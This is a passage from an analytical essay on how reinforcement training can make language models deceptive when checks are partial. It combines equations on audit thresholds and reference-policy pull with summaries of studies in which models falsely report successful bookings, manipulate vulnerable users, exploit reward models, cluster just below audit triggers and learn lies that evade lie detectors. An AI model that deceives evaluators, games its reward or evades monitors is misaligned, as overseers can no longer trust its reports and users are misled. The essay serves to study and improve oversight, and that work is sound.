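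Reward spreads rare deception just as slowly. With an advantage of 1, a deceptive output with a 0.1% share takes about 1,000 time units to reach 50%, and after 500 its share is still only about 0.2%. A developer who measured the share at that point could easily conclude that training was keeping deception rare, when it was making it more common.

Policy gradient is also slow to correct deception that has already taken over, because the factor (1 − *x*)² is then tiny. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the general problem with a game in which a learner wins by matching its opponent's coin. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then the policy-gradient learner almost always chose heads, so it was slow to change to tails. When the researchers added a third move that always lost, the learner's shortfall grew in proportion to the length of the game,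 while the shortfall of an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation did not grow. A developer who starts checking for deception late in a training run could find it similarly slow to correct.

A one-line change makes policy-gradient training behave like the replicator equation. This would remove rare deception faster when checks are adequate and spread it faster when they are not. It also makes training noisier, because a program that learns from samples has to give extra weight to unlikely outputs to imitate natural selection. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 counts 1,000 times. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary policy gradient cancels this extra weight, while the replicator version keeps it and therefore has more variable updates.

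Chance also affects ordinary training. Suppose each update uses 10,000 outputs, of which ten are deceptive, the penalty is nine times the gain, and the detection probability is 11%, just above the threshold. In 31% of updates the evaluator catches none of the ten, and the update makes deception more likely. The larger penalties in the other updates outweigh these increases only on average.

### Why real training can be faster

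The policy-gradient equation assumes a separate logit for the choice between honesty and deception on each prompt. But prompts share the same parameters, so rewarding or penalizing common false reports can also affect rare ones on other prompts. Many training programs also rescale the scores or select which outputs to learn from.

The change can be much faster. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the language model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the language model mentioned it. The language model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. It had already had safety training and rarely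 behaved badly at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Each round used only conversations with especially good or bad ratings, which may partly explain why deception increased so quickly. If 1% of conversations are deceptive and users rate those highest, the deceptive conversations make up a fifth of the best-rated 5%. A language model that learns mainly from those examples could become much more deceptive in one round. Each round also contains many small updates, so the result does not directly contradict the equation. However, the equation poorly predicts how long deception will stay rare under this kind of training.

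### The pull towards a reference policy

So far, training has pushed deception towards either 0% or 100% whenever the detection probability stays fixed. Developers often add a term that prevents such extremes by penalizing the language model for moving away from a reference policy, usually its own policy before reward training. The size of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the reference share of deceptive outputs is *x*₀, the divergence for a two-way choice is

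*x* ln(*x*/*x*₀) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *x*₀)).

Training then maximizes *xA* minus β times this quantity, where β is the strength of the pull. The best share is where a small increase in *x* gains as much reward as it loses through divergence. Differentiating gives *A* = β × [ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) − ln(*x*₀/(1 − *x*₀))], and rearranging this gives

odds of deception = reference odds × e^(*A*/β).

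With a reference share of 1% and β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.25 raises the share to about 11%, while an advantage of −0.25 lowers it to about 0.08%. The table shows how the share depends on the detection probability when the gain from uncaught deception is 0.5 and the penalty is 2. With these values, the threshold detection probability is 20%.

| Detection probability *q* | Advantage *A* | Deceptive share | Undetected deceptive share |
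|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 0.375 | 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 11% | 9.9% |
| 15% | 0.125 | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 30% | −0.25 | 0.08% | 0.06% |

The deceptive share now falls smoothly as checks improve, and each extra percentage point of detection reduces the odds of deception by 22%. The share can therefore be intermediate even if the evaluator never changes its checking rate. In the earlier example with a penalty of 9 and a gain of 1, detection probabilities of 9% and 11% led to opposite extremes. With the pull and reference share from the table, they would lead to deceptive shares of 2.7% and 0.4%.

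A weaker pull increases the effect of both rewards and penalties. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the deceptive share from 11% to 60% if the detection probability is 10%, but reduces it from 0.08% to 0.007% if the detection probability is 30%. Strengthening the pull therefore reduces deception only if the detection probability is below the threshold.

If the reference policy already deceives half the time, a detection probability of 30% still leaves 7.6% of outputs deceptive. The pull toward the reference policy, which helps keep the language model from learning deception, also preserves deception it has already learned.

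The pull toward the reference policy does not solve the problem of an evaluator that checks only when checking is worthwhile. If the evaluator stops checking whenever fewer than 2.5% of outputs are deceptive, as in the earlier example, the share still settles at 2.5%. The only difference is that a detection probability of 16% is enough to keep it there, because the pull also holds the share down.

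These results describe where training ends if it continues long enough, but a real run may stop well before it reaches the calculated share. They also assume that the language model can freely adjust its behaviour on each prompt.

### Deception confined to some prompts

As in the earlier example of coding and writing tasks, deception may increase reward on only some kinds of prompt. Suppose automatic tests make the advantage −0.25 on 98% of prompts, but no test exists for the other 2%, where the advantage is 1. With β = 0.1 and a reference share of 1%, the deceptive share is 0.08% on the first kind of prompt, 99.6% on the second, and 2.1% overall.

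An evaluator deciding whether to read outputs by hand may see only the overall frequency of deceptive outputs. If reading an output costs 1, catching a deceptive one is worth 50 and the reader recognises 80% of them, checking a random output returns 0.83 on average. That is less than it costs, so the evaluator has no reason to check. Checking an output from the 2% of prompts would return about 40, but the evaluator would have to know which prompts those are.

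Williams and colleagues found this kind of concentration in conversations that resembled therapy. Simulated users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. "Gameable" users rated the language model highly if it encouraged their urges, and the others preferred appropriate advice. Descriptions of the users implied that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on the language model and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the language model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave normally with everyone else.

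The resulting language models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test results but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although in some cases the model being trained learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

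The researchers wrote the cues into the user descriptions, so the experiment shows that a language model can learn to use such cues, but not whether real users provide equally clear ones. Encouraging someone's harmful urge doesn't necessarily give them a false belief, so the result is better evidence of targeting than of deception. However, the false booking reports in the same paper show that similar training can produce deception.

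Real users may reveal enough about themselves in a single sentence. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models act as a company's chat assistant and choose between two options in everyday situations. They then gave each assistant a hidden goal of promoting the option it had not recommended. One airline customer, who mentioned that money was extremely tight, had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no hidden goal, but with the goal it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

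Fourteen of the 15 language models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or financial difficulties to do so. Across nine open-source language models, an explicit goal increased the use of the customer's situation as pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was not an issue. The corresponding figure for distress was 6.7 points. But the language models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, so they did not target every weakness.

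These language models were following an instruction, and Jiang and colleagues did not train them to manipulate anyone. But the experiment shows that language models can use a single remark to decide whom to pressure. Models would need this ability for reward training to concentrate their deception on particular users.

It also shows why such behaviour can escape checks. Detectors that the researchers trained on examples classified 79% of replies correctly from the text alone, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models without that training averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their examples. If deception moves to an unfamiliar kind of prompt, checks may therefore be least sensitive where the share of deceptive replies is highest.

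### The loss of credibility

In mimicry models, a signal loses credibility as mimics become more common, which limits their share. Training with a fixed-rule grader lacks this limit because the grader rewards false reports no matter how common they become.

The harm can also come too late to affect the reward. Williams and colleagues note that current reinforcement learning methods maximize only short-term outcomes, while users may discover the consequences later. A user told that a flight is booked may give a good rating that day, then find out at the airport that there is no ticket. Delaying the rating would give users more time to discover the deception. If 30% of customers discovered the missing ticket before they rated the conversation, the detection probability would be 30% even if the developer inspected nothing.

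Human raters who learn from experience do lower their ratings when they discover deception, but training penalizes deceptive outputs for only part of the lost credibility. Suppose that raters initially give 1 to every report of success and 0 to every admission of failure. After they find that 40% of the reports are false, they give every report 0.6, so the advantage of a false report over an admission falls from 1 to 0.6. Each honest report also loses 0.4 because of the false ones, but training does not penalize the false reports for this loss, because it compares outputs with the current average, which has fallen too.

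Raters' distrust alone therefore reduces the reward for deception but does not eliminate it. A false report of success takes no more effort than an honest admission of failure, so deception is still rewarded as long as raters give reports of success any more credit than admissions. A mimic's disguise, by contrast, lowers its survival.

### Selection among language models

Developers also select between whole language models. They may train several variants and build the next version from the one with the best scores. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward from each training run because they expected developers to choose it in practice. This selection is closer to natural selection than policy gradient is, because a successful variant passes on its whole policy, including outputs that were too rare to affect its training. If one of 100 variants deceives more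 than the others and scores best because of it, keeping only that variant makes its behaviour universal in a single step.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. Each program proposes descendants, and its fitness is the amount of computing power humans give them. Fitness does not have to increase, because a program may design successors worse than itself. Harris proves that average fitness reaches its highest attainable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. The locked copies preserve any improvement.

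He then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the humans who allocate computing power. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 1, a program can reach the highest total, 11, only by maximizing both. Selection therefore maximizes deception even when deception contributes much less than capability, though this may take a long time. If a deceptive lineage has a fitness of 11 and an equally capable honest one has 10, the odds of deception grow by 10% per generation, so a deceptive share of 0.1% would need about 73 generations to reach half.

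The proof requires capability and deception to be independent, so that a program can have the maximum of both. If deception used up effort that could have gone into capability, the best program might deceive little or not at all. The proof also assumes that the people who allocate computing power never change their criteria in response to deception, so a program cannot lose credibility.

Harris suggests that objective criteria, such as performance on a computational task, would reduce selection for deceiving human evaluators. This is plausible if the criterion measures the work itself. But a program that reads only an agent's final report is as easy to mislead as a person, so replacing people with automatic graders is not enough.

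*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) allows evaluators to change. Each simulated AI system is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal, which determines how well it does on a test, and a true value, which can be positive or negative. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value. Systems with higher test scores are more likely to have descendants, whatever the true value of their beliefs.

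In one version, the beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. The benign and deceptive clusters had equally strong signals on average, and the neutral cluster had a weaker one. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the final population was deceptive. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the 10% is the weight of one cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, some of which come from the other clusters. If the other two clusters had equal weights and selection removed the neutral one completely, the deceptive cluster would grow only from 10% to 18%. Much of the apparent tripling may therefore come from the change in what is counted.

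The cluster result occurs because selection acts the same way on benign and deceptive beliefs that share a signal, so it increases both at the expense of neutral ones. In a simpler version with one cluster, stronger selection made a population settle faster but had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

Eicher then tried several ways to reduce deception. Updating the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not improve scores and lowered the true value of the population. Improving the evaluator, so that signals matched true values more closely, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both methods with random changes to the beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased true value, while test scores stayed about the same. The paper's conclusion describes this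 as an improvement on all three measures, but its results show improvement on only two.

The lower scores under a better evaluator are not necessarily a disadvantage, since a stricter test should give lower scores to beliefs that passed undeservedly before. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The simulation represents beliefs as abstract numbers with mostly fixed values, and it includes nothing like a language model learning what a particular evaluator fails to notice.

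*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used six real language models as companies bidding for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had private information about its own limitations, while the client, another language model, saw only the bidders' messages. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. An auditor with access to the private information counted false claims, but its findings did not affect who won.

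When the researchers gave no instruction about deception, the bidders' average win rate rose from 6% to 37% after they revised their instructions, and the average share of turns containing a false claim rose from 48% to 63%. However, 84% to 94% of sessions already contained at least one false claim before the revision, so the experiment does not show how deception spreads when it is rare. The much larger increase in wins suggests that the bidders became more persuasive in other ways.

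Bidders still made false claims after a revision that steered them towards honesty. Gemini won every contract after this revision, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after a revision without such guidance. Strategies developed with encouragement to deceive also worked better in nine new scenarios than those developed with encouragement to be honest, though nine scenarios are too few to establish a general advantage.

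Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative cannot displace once most of the population follows it. Their experiment did not test this, since it had a single round of revision and no population in which a few honest bidders could compete with many deceptive ones. Clients also could not remember which bidders had broken their promises. Deceptive bidders risked neither detection nor loss of reputation, so nothing offset their gains. A market in which clients shared information about bidders could favour different ones.

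## Experiments that vary checks and penalties while language models are trained

According to the threshold *g*/(*g* + *F*), a developer who checks fewer outputs can compensate with a larger penalty. Some researchers test such ideas on language models with prompts alone. For example, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) derived almost the same threshold in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* for a trading agent that may misreport to a risk manager, but they trained neither agent. To find out how checks affect the frequency of deception, researchers have to train the same language model several times under different checks.

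### Rare large penalties and frequent small ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) raised the checking rate while lowering the penalty to keep their product constant. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its answers were scored by a reward model, a language model that has learned from examples to score answers. This reward model was small and made mistakes, so the model in training could raise its score without writing better answers. The researchers took the average score from two larger reward models as the true quality. They call the difference between the small reward model's score and the true quality "rent", after the economists' term for income that comes without producing anything.

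An audit replaced an output's everyday score with its true quality. If the unearned part of the everyday score exceeded a tolerance, the audit also subtracted *F* times the excess. Only 10% of outputs exceeded this tolerance before reward training. The audit rates were 2%, 5% and 20%, with *F* set to 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the expected penalty for a given excess was the same at all three rates.

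Suppose an output gains one unit of everyday score without becoming any better. If the unearned part of its score is below the tolerance, the expected reward rises by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the audit rate. Above the tolerance, the expected reward falls by *p*, because the expected penalty of 1 cancels the unit gained and audits remove a fraction *p* of that unit. At all three audit rates, exploiting the reward model therefore raises the expected reward up to the tolerance, and further exploitation lowers it. The incentive to stop is stronger at 20% than at 2%, but this calculation is no reason to expect a large difference.

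The table gives results after 600 updates. The win rate is how often two judges, both language models from an unrelated family, preferred the trained policy's answer to one from the same language model before reward training. The unearned share is the fraction of the gain in everyday score that came without a matching gain in true quality.

| Audits | Outputs audited | *F* | Win rate | Unearned share of gain |
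|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, no penalty | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Every output, no penalty | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that frequent mild audits work better than rare severe ones. Across the three random conditions with a penalty, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Nearly all of the increase came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and the three runs at 5% varied more than the others, so the experiment provides little evidence about the shape of the relationship.

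The unearned share, by contrast, was almost the same at 2% and 5%, as the calculation predicts, and about half of what it was without audits. Rare severe audits therefore discouraged exploitation but hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues prefer the win rate because audits feed the true quality score into training, so that score is no longer a neutral test. This concern is fair, but the win rate measures how good the answers are, and a policy could exploit its evaluator less without writing better answers.

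Noise is one reason for the difference in win rates. Each update used 512 outputs, so a 2% rate meant about ten audits. Since only a tenth of outputs exceeded the tolerance at first, an update would contain about one penalty, and 36% of updates would contain none. At a 20% rate, an update would contain about ten penalties. A penalty of 50 also has a very large effect. The lowest score relative to the average was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at the 20% rate and −1.3 without audits, so a few outputs dominated the updates. The inspection game does not include this noise, because its players respond to average payoffs.

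Many training programs rescale the scores in each update by their spread, but the researchers did not. Rescaling would shrink a penalty of 50 and might remove some of the noise, but it would also shrink the differences between the scores of the other outputs in that update.

Another possible reason is that more audits give the policy more information about true quality. To test this, the researchers audited 5% of outputs without a penalty, which raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with the penalty. They infer that deterrence explains most of the effect. That is reasonable at 5%, but they did not run the same comparison at 20%, where four times as many outputs received the true score.

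### Exploitation and deception

Exploiting a reward model includes more than deceiving an evaluator. In this pairing of policy and reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned score that training added, and longer answers were associated with about 22%, though the two overlap. Formatting such as a bulleted list doesn't give a reader a false belief. The audit results therefore show how checks affect exploitation in general, and deception may respond differently.

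Wang and colleagues measured something closer to deception. They asked policies trained with either of two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, Meta's family of language models, about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist. An honest answer would be that the item could not be verified. The table gives the share of answers that presented invented details as fact, and the share of ordinary factual questions that the policy left unanswered.

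| Policy | Reward model | Invented details | No answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reward training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before reward training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. Before reward training, the Qwen-based model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty, and the policies trained with it learned to invent details almost every time. The Llama-based model favoured responses that explained how to look something up, and the policies trained with it learned to give those even when they could have answered the question.

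The researchers also tested whether the policies adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Neither reward model scored this much higher than resisting the suggestion, and the tendency persisted, staying within nine percentage points of its starting value. Invented details, by contrast, became more common when they were rewarded more. This difference supports defining a deceptive output as one that becomes more common because of its reward.

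The scores do not fully explain the results. The Llama-based reward model also scored the Llama policy's fabricated answers 0.56 above honest uncertainty, yet training made them much rarer, presumably because deflecting the question scored even higher. The starting rates of 83% and 95% also left little room for an increase. Most importantly, the researchers gave these questions only to policies trained without audits, so the study shows that reward can spread fabrication but does not show that audits would reduce it.

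### Random and targeted audits

Targeted audits select suspicious outputs instead of random ones. Wang and colleagues audited an output whenever the Qwen-based reward model's score exceeded the Llama-based one's by more than a fixed threshold. They set this threshold to select 5% of outputs before reward training. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

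Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial check, 2.3 points above random audits at a 5% rate (interval −1.0 to 5.3), but they also used more audits. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.28 points with random audits at 5% and by 0.26 points with targeted audits. With random audits at 20%, it rose by only 0.08 points per thousand, so extra random audits quickly became less useful.

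If a fixed rule decides which outputs are audited, a policy can also learn which outputs will escape audit. Economists who study taxes look for "bunching", an unusually large number of people who report incomes just below a threshold where taxes or inspections increase. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the scores that triggered audits. They found 3.7% more outputs just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, where the threshold had no consequences. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only weak evidence that the policy was avoiding audits. The overall audit rate rose, so the policy was not avoiding them on a large scale.

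### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found much stronger adaptation when a detector decided which outputs were examined more closely. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example gives an AI assistant background information, some of it sensitive, and a user's question, with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the background. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, which estimates from a language model's internal activity whether an answer is a lie. They used 90% for reward training and the rest for testing.

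In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, cheap raters preferred a convincing lie to the truth, while experts recognised lies. A detector examined every answer and sent those it flagged to the experts. A lie that escaped the detector scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a caught lie scored −1. The researchers simulated all the raters with fixed probabilities, using these scores to determine how often a rater preferred the lie in each pair. An uncaught lie beat the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give the figure for a caught lie as 5%, but their formula gives 12%. The formula gives 5% for a difference of three points, which is the gap between a caught lie and an uncaught one.

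The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to score the policy's own answers. They trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient method that is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from the policy's own outputs. They also tried DPO (direct preference optimization), an *off-policy* method that learns from the fixed pairs of answers without sampling new ones. The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

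An uncaught lie scores 1 more than the truth, and a caught lie scores 2 less. The detector examines every answer, so the probability of catching a lie equals the detector's sensitivity, and training should favour honesty when that sensitivity is above one third. If we use the rater probabilities instead of the scores, the threshold is 38%.

The results with GRPO were far from this. When the detector's sensitivity was below about 70%, the trained policies lied in the overwhelming majority of answers. In the runs that the researchers examined in detail, the policies lied in 8% of answers at a sensitivity of 95% and in 93% at a sensitivity of 57%. The original language model had lied in about 22% of its answers, so training made it more honest with the better detector and much less honest with the worse one. The detector's sensitivity mattered far less with DPO, whose policies lied in 15% of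 answers at a sensitivity of 82% and in under 25% at realistic sensitivities.

The pull towards the reference policy makes the GRPO result harder to explain. At a sensitivity of 57%, a lie receives an average reward of 0.29, which is 0.71 less than the truth receives. Under the formula for a two-way choice between honesty and lying, the share of lies would fall from 22% to about 0.02% with the pull of 0.1 that Cundy and Gleave used.

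### Why average sensitivity misleads

The calculation is wrong because it treats every lie as equally likely to escape detection, when some kinds escape much more often than others. A policy that samples many answers and learns from their scores can shift towards those kinds. The detector then catches a smaller share of the policy's lies, even though it would still catch the same share of the original examples. Predators likewise avoid the best mimics, so the hoverflies that survive are harder to recognise than those that hatched.

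This effect can be large. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's answers are lies. Of these lies, 70% are conspicuous, and the detector catches 98% of them. The other 30% are inconspicuous, and it catches 5% of them. The detector's average sensitivity is 70%, twice the threshold. The average reward is −0.94 for a conspicuous lie, 1.85 for an inconspicuous lie and 1 for the truth. With a pull of 0.1, training removes almost all the conspicuous lies but raises the inconspicuous ones from 0.3% to 94% of all answers, so the detector then catches only 5% of the policy's lies.

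The threshold therefore has to hold for each kind of lie that the policy can produce, just as it has to hold for each kind of violation when an inspected party chooses the one least likely to be found. In training, a lie that escapes detection can be reinforced without anyone choosing it, as long as the policy sometimes produces it and the reward model scores it well.

This also explains why DPO gave different results. It learns from one fixed pair of answers per prompt, so it gets little information about which of its own lies would escape detection, though it does learn that raters prefer lies more often when the detector is less sensitive. If DPO simply copied the raters' average preference, about 23% of answers would be lies at a sensitivity of 82%, somewhat more than the 15% that Cundy and Gleave found. Sampling lets GRPO find lies that escape detection much more often than the average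 lie. Cundy and Gleave regard this exploration as one of three factors that determine whether training produces honesty, along with the detector's sensitivity and the strength of the pull toward the original model.

A stronger pull limits how far the policy can move towards lies that escape detection. In the example, raising the pull from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the final share of lies from 94% to 18%, and raising it to 0.5 lowers the share to 1.6%. Cundy and Gleave found the same tendency at a sensitivity of about 70%, where the share of lies fell towards zero as they strengthened the pull. A pull below 0.05 left undetected lies at about 90%. At a sensitivity of about 90%, the pull made much less difference.

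The example does not match the experiment at high sensitivity, though. If only 3% of the reference policy's lies were inconspicuous, the average sensitivity would be 95%, but the formula would still give a final share of about 60%. The share in the experiment was 8%, so something else must have kept those policies honest.

Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model did not learn that uncaught lies score well. At a sensitivity of 95%, only about 2,900 of the 58,500 training pairs contain an uncaught lie, so a reward model could easily learn that lies score badly without learning the exceptions. They tested this with a second reward model trained on the exact scores instead of the raters' noisy preferences. With this model, the detector needed a sensitivity about 15 percentage points higher before the policy became honest. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the reward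 model's ability to recognise uncaught lies changed gradually with sensitivity, while the policy's behaviour changed abruptly.

If the suggestion is right, some of the honesty in these experiments came from a weakness in the reward model. That is a poor thing to rely on, because developers try to make reward models more accurate.

### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with five Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models of up to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave are among its five authors, so this is a replication by the same group. The researchers used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the pull toward the reference policy during training, so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference. They also give the corrected figure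 of 12% for a caught lie.

Sensitive detectors again produced mostly honest policies. At a sensitivity of 99%, the undetected deceptive share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust at sensitivities of 80% or more but less clear below that, and the researchers ran few experiments with the largest model. The shares are higher than one might expect at 99% sensitivity, perhaps because the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the detector was at least 99.9% certain, whatever cut-off they had used in training. Some of the "undetected" lies might therefore have been caught during training.

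Two opposing effects contributed to this trend. When the detector's sensitivity was 80% or less, larger reward models more strongly preferred undetected lies to the truth, which should have led to more deception. But larger reference policies lied less to begin with, and the pull kept the trained policies close to them. In a statistical analysis, the reward model's preference and the reference policy's deception had similar effects in 12 of the 14 sets of experiments. The evidence supports only the claim that detectors of this kind worked better on larger language models that were already more honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues interpret the trend more broadly, as evidence that detectors can keep pace with more capable language models.

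The detector also has to be trained on data similar to the answers it will check. At high sensitivities, a detector trained on answers from other language models flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter model being trained. At a sensitivity of 90%, detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers. In the standard procedure, these false alarms only waste the experts' time, because the experts recognise that the flagged answers are true.

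A simpler procedure uses no experts after the detector is trained and gives every flagged answer −1, so false alarms reduce the reward for honesty. On average, a truthful answer then earns 1 − 2*f* and a lie earns 2 − 3*s*, where *f* is the detector's false-alarm rate and *s* is its sensitivity. Honesty earns more on average when *s* is above (1 + 2*f*)/3, which is two thirds if half of all truthful answers are flagged. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a similar case, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 50%, and found no increase in undetected lies. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary test of the simpler procedure, however, lying increased again at sensitivities between 90% and 100%. They suggest that false alarms let the reward model learn what the detector responds to, an effect that the average rewards above do not include.

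### Whether to use a detector in training

Cundy and Gleave think that developers will use detectors in this way because it saves expert labour. They compare it with having experts label the same number of answers chosen at random. In one case, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Finding those 300 lies takes 3,000 labels, and reviewing the flagged answers takes another 15,000. If the experts spent all 18,000 labels at random, they would check 15% of answers, which is below the one third needed to make lying unprofitable. With the detector, the average lie is unprofitable.

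The detector's advantage over random checks disappears when lies are common. If half of the answers are lies, a detector with 80% sensitivity uses 54,600 labels. The same number of random checks would cover 45.5% of answers, which is enough. The average rewards that Cundy and Gleave report for random checks do not match their formula, but the correct values lead to the same conclusions.

This comparison assumes that the policy does not adapt to the detector, as they point out. If the policy does adapt, random checks have an advantage because every answer has the same chance of reaching an expert, whatever it looks like. A developer could combine the two methods by also sending experts a random sample of unflagged answers. With the penalty in this experiment, experts would have to check a third of the unflagged answers to deter even lies that the detector always misses, or fewer if the penalty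 were larger. Neither study tested this combination.

The results can be read as supporting training with a detector if developers meet conditions that Cundy and Gleave list: detector sensitivity above 90% on relevant material, off-policy training where possible, a strong pull towards an honest reference policy, and separate monitoring that is not used in training. The larger experiments support the importance of detector sensitivity and an honest reference policy.

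The results can also support keeping detectors out of training. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under these rewards is still to lie in ways that escape detection. Training with an inadequate detector produced policies that lied almost all the time and almost always escaped that detector. The developer would then have more deception and a less useful detector. The detector still scored many of the lies as more suspicious than truthful answers, so a lower cut-off could have caught them, but only with more false alarms.

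The more convincing reading depends on whether a developer can tell in advance that the conditions hold. Sensitivity is the hardest to establish, because a test on existing lies does not measure how well the detector will catch lies that the policy learns later. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the most capable language models could maintain a strong pull, since methods for training language models to reason use an increasingly weak pull. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence about this dataset than about training in general. In every example, the background information contradicts the lie, and each comparison is between one truth and one lie. Real raters would also compare two truthful answers or two false ones.

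A more direct way to use a detector is to subtract its score from the reward. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues found that this can teach a policy to evade the detector, but that a strong enough pull or a heavy enough penalty prevents it. The conditions that prevent evasion are thus similar with or without a reward model between the detector and the policy.

### Training the evaluator as well

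In all of these experiments, the detector or the audit rule stayed the same while the policy changed. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained both sides. In their game, a "solver" produces an answer and an "auditor" decides whether to challenge it. The auditor earns *B* for exposing a bad answer, loses *k* for each audit and loses a further *a* if it challenges a good one. Their equilibrium has a share of bad answers equal to

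(*k* + *a*) / (*B* + *a*),

and the auditor checks a fraction *g*/(*g* + *F*) of answers. This is the inspection equilibrium with perfect detection and an extra term for false accusations. If an audit costs 1 and a catch is worth 50, the share of bad answers is 2% when *a* is 0 and 18% when *a* is 10. An auditor that loses a lot by challenging good work therefore tolerates far more bad work. The solver's penalty affects only the auditing rate, which is the paradox of penalties again.

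Agarwal and colleagues point out that training will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they let a control program change the rewards during training. Every so often the program chose one of eight sets of rewards for the solver and auditor, favouring sets that had recently produced good results. The researchers wanted to keep the solver honest without the constant audits that would otherwise be necessary.

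The researchers tested this on programming problems with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, saw the program and could write a test intended to make it fail. The researchers compared the changing rewards with two sets of fixed rewards and with a solver trained alone. The table gives the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program, which they call hallucination.

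| Training | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The difference is large, but the researchers ran each kind of training only once. The result is also weaker evidence about deception under partial checking than the design suggests. A wrong program may be an honest mistake, and the solver did not write a report that claimed more than it had achieved. Submitting a program instead of declining implies some confidence in it, so submitting a wrong one is loosely comparable to falsely reporting success. The training program also ran reference tests on every submitted program, so it caught errors that the auditor's partial checks had missed.

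The experiment also does not isolate the effect of a penalty because the control program changed several rewards at once. A clean test of the paradox would raise only the solver's penalty, let the auditor adapt, and measure how often the auditor checked and how many bad answers remained.

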